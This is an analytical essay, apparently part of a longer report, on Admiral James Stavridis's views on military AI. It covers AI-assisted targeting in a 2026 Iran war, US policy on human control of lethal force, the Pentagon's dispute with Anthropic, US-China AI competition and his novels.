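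Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. It now combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven can suggest which unit should attack a target, with what weapons and from which direction. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them. After a strike, it can go through damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

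This is close to the adviser Stavridis described, at least for choosing targets, but Claude's part is narrower than headlines about an "AI war" suggest. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, explained that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images.

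The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Manson reports 1,000 on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. These averages don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people work at once and planners choose some targets long in advance. The time pressure is greatest for "dynamic" targets, which appear during the fighting. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, estimated at the Council on Foreign Relations' June 2026 panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that the whole process for these targets could take less than ten minutes. A senior commander normally decides whether to strike.

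Cooper said in March that AI let his staff sift huge amounts of data in seconds and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The speed is well documented, but it is much less clear whether the decisions were smarter, in the sense of killing fewer civilians by mistake.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps had never recorded the school's conversion to civilian use, and that it was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But Klare considers AI's role unclear, and American officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely to be the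 cause than new technology.

In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, also blamed old intelligence. He pointed out that people had validated the strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews.

These explanations are compatible. An outdated record can put a school on a list, software can rank it as a military site, and a reviewer who consults the same record can approve it. If this is what happened, the outdated record was the original cause, but the review also failed, because it is meant to catch such errors. Whether AI made the error more likely depends on facts that are not public, especially whether a person would have chosen the building without the software and whether the pace of the first day shortened the review.

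Minab is a harder case for Stavridis than the Vincennes because the stored information was wrong in 2026, whereas in 1988 the ship's computers held the correct altitude and people misread it. An AI adviser could still have helped at Minab by comparing the old map with newer images and warning that the building had become a school. Either nobody had set up such a check or it did not prevent the strike.

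Fecteau nevertheless worries that officers will increasingly confirm a model's reasoning instead of challenging it. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become a formality, and Shanahan sees a risk of rubber-stamping when commanders demand ever more targets. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how often people wrongly accept Maven's recommendations.

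### Error rates and the number of strikes

The disagreement is about whether AI advice reduces or increases wrongful strikes when decisions are fast. Both sides could be partly right, because AI can lower the share of strikes that are mistakes while raising the total number of mistakes. Suppose a force without AI strikes 4,000 targets and 2% are mistakes, for a total of 80. With AI, it strikes 13,000 targets and only 1% are mistakes, but the total rises to 130. (These error rates are invented.) In his column, Stavridis considers only the lower share of mistakes. A faster campaign might also shorten a war, which would count in AI's favor.

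The Pentagon could answer much of this from its own records. For each target, researchers would need to know:

- whether software or a person first proposed it
- how old the supporting intelligence was
- how long the reviewers had, and whether they raised objections
- what an independent inquiry later found at the site

They could then compare similar targets chosen with and without AI, keeping dynamic targets separate from those planned in advance. Counting the mistakes would also take work. Missy Ryan, the journalist who chaired the June panel, recalled that Cooper had attributed at least a dozen reported incidents of civilian harm to partner forces' munitions and had strongly implied that many were Israeli strikes.

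An exercise would give clearer evidence. Officers would review target lists to which the organizers had added schools and hospitals with misleading records. Only some officers would get AI advice, and the time limit would vary. If the officers with AI caught more of the planted errors even when rushed, Stavridis's optimism would look justified. If they caught fewer, officers would need more time to review the advice, even though AI delivers it faster.

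Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, doubts that current human oversight can survive targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to decide in advance which judgments must stay human, and also to use AI to improve oversight. He notes that British practice separates whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. Even if an AI adviser identified every target correctly, people would still have to judge whether a strike was wise.

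### What American policy requires

In their 2024 essay, Ackerman and Stavridis wrote that the United States insisted a human "must always remain in the loop" before an AI-based system carried out a lethal strike. They doubted that U.S. adversaries would show the same restraint.

The first claim overstates the policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, sets the policy. Shanahan told the June panel that nothing in the directive prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and weapons that choose their own targets must pass two senior reviews, one before design and one before fielding. A commander could apparently meet the judgment standard by deciding when and where to release such a weapon, without approving each target, which falls short of having a human in the loop.

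Ackerman and Stavridis were closer to describing practice. Cooper has said that people made the final strike decisions in the Iran war. But commanders can change a practice more easily than Congress can change a law, and the directive is only internal policy.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and requires a further review every year. The memorandum holds commanders accountable and requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not require a person to approve each use of lethal force. A weapon that a person supervises and can stop might meet this definition, although a fast weapon may leave too little time to intervene.

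The evidence on adversaries is mixed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous and says Russia is not constrained by Western ethical limits. But it also concludes that no country has fielded a drone that can reliably do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Russia's intentions are therefore better evidence for the essay's warning than its current capabilities are.

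### A ban, binding limits or more freedom

The moral case for a ban is that machines should not decide whom to kill. According to Bateman and Manson, the UN Secretary-General has called fully autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. The practical case is that a person who must approve each attack has at least a chance to catch errors in automatic target recognition, which Manson reports has not worked well on American drones. In one project the software could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but the military struggled to install it on different kinds of drones.

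Brianna Rosen of Oxford University argues for stronger law but not a complete ban. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, she says that neither law nor policy has dealt adequately with AI that helps choose targets but does not fire. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover most of Maven's work.

On the other side, CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. Another argument against limits is that if every strike needed a person's approval, a drone whose link to its operator was jammed could not attack. CSIS calls for more experiments but still supports some rules, and it wants the directive to cover targeting software as well as drones.

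How much military advantage would be lost by limiting autonomous attacks probably depends on where the fighting is. Manson described an argument that the military could accept more errors in an area of open sea that civilian ships had already left. In a city, the same error rate could kill many civilians. A rule that required human approval near civilians but allowed autonomous attacks on warships in a declared zone would keep much of the advantage. The rule would be difficult to enforce because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or software chose a target.

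### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 human control became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025. In January 2026 it decided to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on keeping bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A day before the Pentagon's deadline in late February, he said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026).

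On March 4 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk, using a law meant for foreign threats to defense systems. American forces were relying on Claude in Iran at the time. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" wording and negotiated safeguards that reportedly included a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, although Rosen notes that the contract is not public. In June, NSPM-11 directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on.

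On August 27 a federal judge blocked the designation as unlawful retaliation, according to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). The ruling protects Anthropic from that punishment but does not limit what the military may do with other companies' models. The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

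Searches found no statement by Stavridis on the dispute, although it concerned a safeguard that he and Ackerman had presented as settled American policy.

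## Competition with China and Russia, and the influence of his writing

Stavridis wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster mainly because he thinks China and Russia are gaining on the United States and its allies. In his interviews and essays, he discusses the danger of falling behind far more than the danger of moving too fast.

### From a slight edge to an arms race

In *War With China Over Taiwan Is Not A Fictional Worry*, a spring 2021 interview with Gardels, Stavridis said the United States had "a slight edge" over China in offensive cyber technology, AI, machine learning and quantum computing. He said the edge was shrinking fast and saw a strong possibility that China would lead in all four within 10 to 15 years. As evidence he cited the National Security Commission on AI, an official panel led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary.

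He was calmer about military power as a whole, and in GZERO Media's *How a US-China war could happen*, also from 2021, he thought the United States would probably keep its edge. He estimated that 75% to 80% of spending on research and procurement still went to older types of weapons. He wanted new technology to get half immediately and 70% eventually. He also wanted simple backups, such as sextants and older aircraft, in case China attacked the networks that modern forces depend on.

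Stavridis was using stronger language by March 2024, when he and Ackerman wrote that an AI arms race would define this century as the nuclear one had defined the last. They expected the winner to gain a profound military advantage. But their own comparison counts against this, because the nuclear race had no such winner. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and the race still ended with two arsenals that neither side could safely attack.

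Stavridis turned to Russia in *Ukraine War Has NATO Lagging on the Other Big Threat*, a July 2024 Bloomberg column published between his AI columns of 2023 and 2026. He named cybersecurity and AI as NATO's biggest challenges apart from Ukraine and concluded that the alliance was "losing the race". He gave specifics on cybersecurity, writing that NATO had no equivalent of US Cyber Command, that its center in Estonia mostly did policy work, and that members were reluctant to share their best tools for fear of leaks.

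His evidence on AI was thinner. His Russian examples were fake websites and deepfake videos, and he said battlefield uses would come "over time". His best point was that Russia was learning in a real war while NATO had only tests and hypothetical cases. American forces have since used AI on a large scale against Iran, so that point now applies mainly to NATO's other members.

During the 2024 presidential campaign, in GZERO Media's *The future of war*, Stavridis proposed a "new triad", borrowing the term for nuclear bombers, missiles and submarines. Its three parts are unmanned systems, from satellites to systems on the seabed; cyber and AI; and special forces, which for him include cyber experts, drone pilots and AI engineers as well as Navy SEALs. He expected the United States to remain the leading military power for the next five years.

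In early 2025 Stavridis said in the 3 Takeaways podcast episode *Former Supreme Allied Commander of NATO James Stavridis Does Not Mince Words* that the United States lacked a real China strategy. He proposed one with five parts: technology, diplomacy, military strength, cultural exchange and economics. He put technology first because of the "foot race" in AI and quantum computing. In 2021 he had endorsed a warning from Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top American commander in the Pacific, that China might move against Taiwan within six years. By early 2025 he considered an invasion highly unlikely, but he was as worried as ever about technology.

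### The comparison in 2026

Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a March 2026 study from West Point's Modern War Institute credited American forces with a "commanding" lead in AI. The study counted over 4,000 data centers in the United States and about 400 in China, and noted that export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. These figures measure how much AI a country can run, which is only loosely related to what a ship's crew can do with it.

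In the same article, Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said Chinese academics openly admit in their writing that China can't currently close the gap. The Chinese military has little combat data, and its commanders are used to central control, while AI works best when lower ranks can make decisions.

Drone swarms may be an exception. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan believes China may have overtaken the United States in this area, partly because it already has drone carriers in service. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones. A televised test is weak evidence of how the drones would cope with jamming, but Steckler found American swarming immature too, so the United States has no obvious lead.

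Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related technology that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests they examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for quick experiments. One sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at distances of over 200 miles, and many sought ways to find American ships and submarines. The requests do not show that China already has these capabilities. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found that many Chinese military decision-makers are beginning to see AI as hard to integrate and as a possible source of new weaknesses.

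Nand Mulchandani, then acting head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in 2020 that leadership in military AI depends on the application, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. Judging each application separately still seems best. Stavridis's estimate of a slight American edge now looks too pessimistic for computing power and combat experience, and possibly too generous for swarms. It is too early to judge his forecast that China might take the lead, which runs until sometime between 2031 and 2036.

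### Scharre's contest of adoption

Paul Scharre, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he used the scholar Michael Wallace's definition, in which two rivals raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Spending normally grows 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and more than 10% in an arms race. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of the defense budget. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre put AI's share at about 1% and said it was "not even a priority".

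Recent figures have weakened the spending argument. The 2027 budget request would raise American defense spending by far more than Wallace's 10%, and 3.9% of the total is for AI and joint command systems. China's annual spending on military equipment of all kinds has also passed America's, according to a consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Even so, this may not be an AI arms race. Congress may reject much of the American increase, and AI accounts for at most 13% of that increase.

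Scharre's argument about adoption doesn't depend on budgets. He assumed that the best American laboratories were 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the American military was at least five and perhaps ten years behind the frontier. If so, the laboratories' lead is worth almost nothing in war, and the advantage goes to the military that reorganizes to use AI well. He thinks it is unclear which country is better at this. The five-year estimate now looks too high for targeting, since American forces used Claude against Iran, but it may still be about right for the rest of the military.

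A lead in AI models is also hard to keep. Chinese military researchers have reportedly used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own defense systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

Stavridis has taken both sides of the argument over whether having the best AI or adopting it well matters more, sometimes in the same piece. The 2024 essay predicts a race for "the best AI directing those platforms", a view Scharre rejects. But its main historical example is about adoption. Alexander the Great's army won with a new 16-foot spear because the soldiers learned to fight with it in tight formations. Ackerman and Stavridis wrote that modern militaries had drones but had not yet worked out how to fight with them. Stavridis's complaints about slow Pentagon buying and weak ties with private companies are also about adoption. If the best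 model wins, the money should go into better models, but if adoption decides the outcome, training, purchasing and testing matter more.

### Speed, accidents and arms control

Scharre worries more that competition will leave both sides less safe. If one country automates to act faster, its rivals have to automate as well, and eventually events may move too fast for leaders to stop them. He compares this to high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange, but nobody has similar power over two countries at war. The "swarm versus swarm" contest in the 2024 essay describes this trap well, although Ackerman and Stavridis treat it mainly as a reason to develop the technology first.

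Militaries that believe they are in a race may also skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

American policy now openly accepts more of this risk. In an order quoted by Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy creates a monthly board that can waive requirements that are not set by law, to speed up testing, certification and contracting. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) supports the strategy but recommends continuous evaluation whenever the board grants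 a waiver.

The best reply on Stavridis's behalf is that careful testing does little good if a country loses a war before the tests are finished. Scharre has acknowledged to TIME that his concern about accidents is a minority view among national-security officials, who tend to put staying ahead first. But a lead also carries risks, and he worries that China may field unreliable systems because it feels behind.

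Stavridis supports arms control for cyber weapons but has not applied it to AI. When Gardels asked about negotiated limits on AI and other advanced weapons, Stavridis called for a system of cyber deterrence like the one for nuclear weapons. Later that year, in *The U.S. Risks Catastrophe If It Doesn't Clarify Its Taiwan Strategy*, Stavridis (2021) proposed talks with China on nuclear weapons and cyber tools, hot lines between senior officials, and rules for encounters between the two countries' forces. The rules would set minimum distances and ban ships from turning on the radars that aim weapons. The essay mentions AI only as a means of deterrence.

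The encounter rules could easily cover unmanned craft. Scharre fears accidents such as an autonomous boat colliding with another vessel in contested waters like those near Taiwan. A rule that boats keep their distance would be much easier to check than a limit on AI itself, because each side could observe the other's boats without inspecting any software.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "Involved" could mean approving every strike or only giving a general order days earlier. Probasco and her co-authors think that binding commitments are unlikely but that talks could produce minimum technical standards.

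### The novels

AI matters less in *2034*, the first of Stavridis and Ackerman's three novels, than in the later two. In the book, published in March 2021, China uses cyberattacks to disable American aircraft and warships, sinks the ships and takes Taiwan. Russia cuts internet cables under the Atlantic and seizes territory around Poland, and the war between the United States and China turns nuclear. By the end the Americans rely on an old F/A-18 fighter, much like the backups Stavridis recommended in interviews. He called the book a cautionary tale about miscalculation and compared the danger to Europe's slide into war in 1914.

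Kirkus called the book required reading for national leaders, and the New York Journal of Books praised its technical accuracy, though that praise seems too generous. In the book, China's attack blinds satellites, cuts communications, hides a fleet, and disables ships and aircraft. A real attacker would probably need a separate way into each kind of system, and nearly all of them would have to work at once. Russian cyberattacks have shut down parts of Ukraine's power grid, which is serious but far less than disabling a fleet.

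*2054*, published in March 2024, takes place mostly in the United States. James Stavridis's website describes it as the story of a breakdown in American politics fueled by a radical advance in AI. The main threat is now domestic, rather than a foreign rival getting ahead.

In *2084*, published in May 2026, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil lead an alliance of countries ruined by climate change. The alliance attacks the United States to resettle its people there. An AI called Beginner's Mind, run from India, plans the alliance's war from overall strategy down to tactics. Zacks explains in *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"* that people still decide the outcome. The Indonesian commander improves one of the AI's deceptions because he understands how the enemy will react, and a human source provides intelligence that the AI could not have predicted.

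Zacks, a former CIA officer, gave the book his outlet's top rating and was pleased that human spying mattered in the story. Publishers Weekly gave it a starred review. One reader complained online that the ending was contrived and the book explained almost nothing about weapons or tactics.

The commander in *2084* is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, in which human decision-makers are too slow to keep up with AI swarms. The novel can't show which view is right because its outcome is fictional.

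### Reach, citation and effect

Stavridis has a large audience. *2034* reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list, and newspapers in several countries reprint his columns. *The Admiral's May 2026 Commentary and Media Appearances* lists four Bloomberg columns and 18 other appearances, including on CNBC and Morning Joe. He was promoting *2084* at the time, but the listed titles are mostly about Iran, so much of this audience may never have heard his views on AI.

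There is less evidence that other people use his work on military AI. The Axios summary of the swarm essay and the Lexington Institute's 2013 attack on his ideas show that people who follow defense noticed him, but not that officials relied on him.

Press coverage, interviews and policy studies don't show that Stavridis's writing caused any government decision, but they don't rule it out. Evidence that it did would most likely be in congressional hearings, official documents, military reading lists and war-college courses, and settling the question would require a systematic search of them.

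Some of what he wanted has happened or may happen. The Pentagon has asked for far more money for drones, and congressional appropriators have moved to cut the battleship's funding. But many others were making similar arguments. In October 2026 the retired general David Petraeus called for urgent institutional change and praised the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*). Three months earlier, *Former Air Force secretary dives into the future of war* (Brest, 2026) covered similar warnings from Frank Kendall, who had run the Air Force. Serving officials made the case before either of them. In 2020 Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief buyer, warned of a "digital arms race with China".

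In 2021 Stavridis cited an official commission on AI and a serving admiral on Taiwan, so on those subjects officials clearly influenced him rather than the reverse. It would be easier to credit him with influence if an official named one of his columns as a reason for a decision, or if Congress adopted a proposal that nobody else had made.

Task Force 59 is the closest thing to a personal connection. The Navy created the unit before Stavridis praised it in his column, so the column can't have led to its creation. If he did influence the task force, he more likely did so as the former boss of its commander, Michael Brasseur, than as a columnist.
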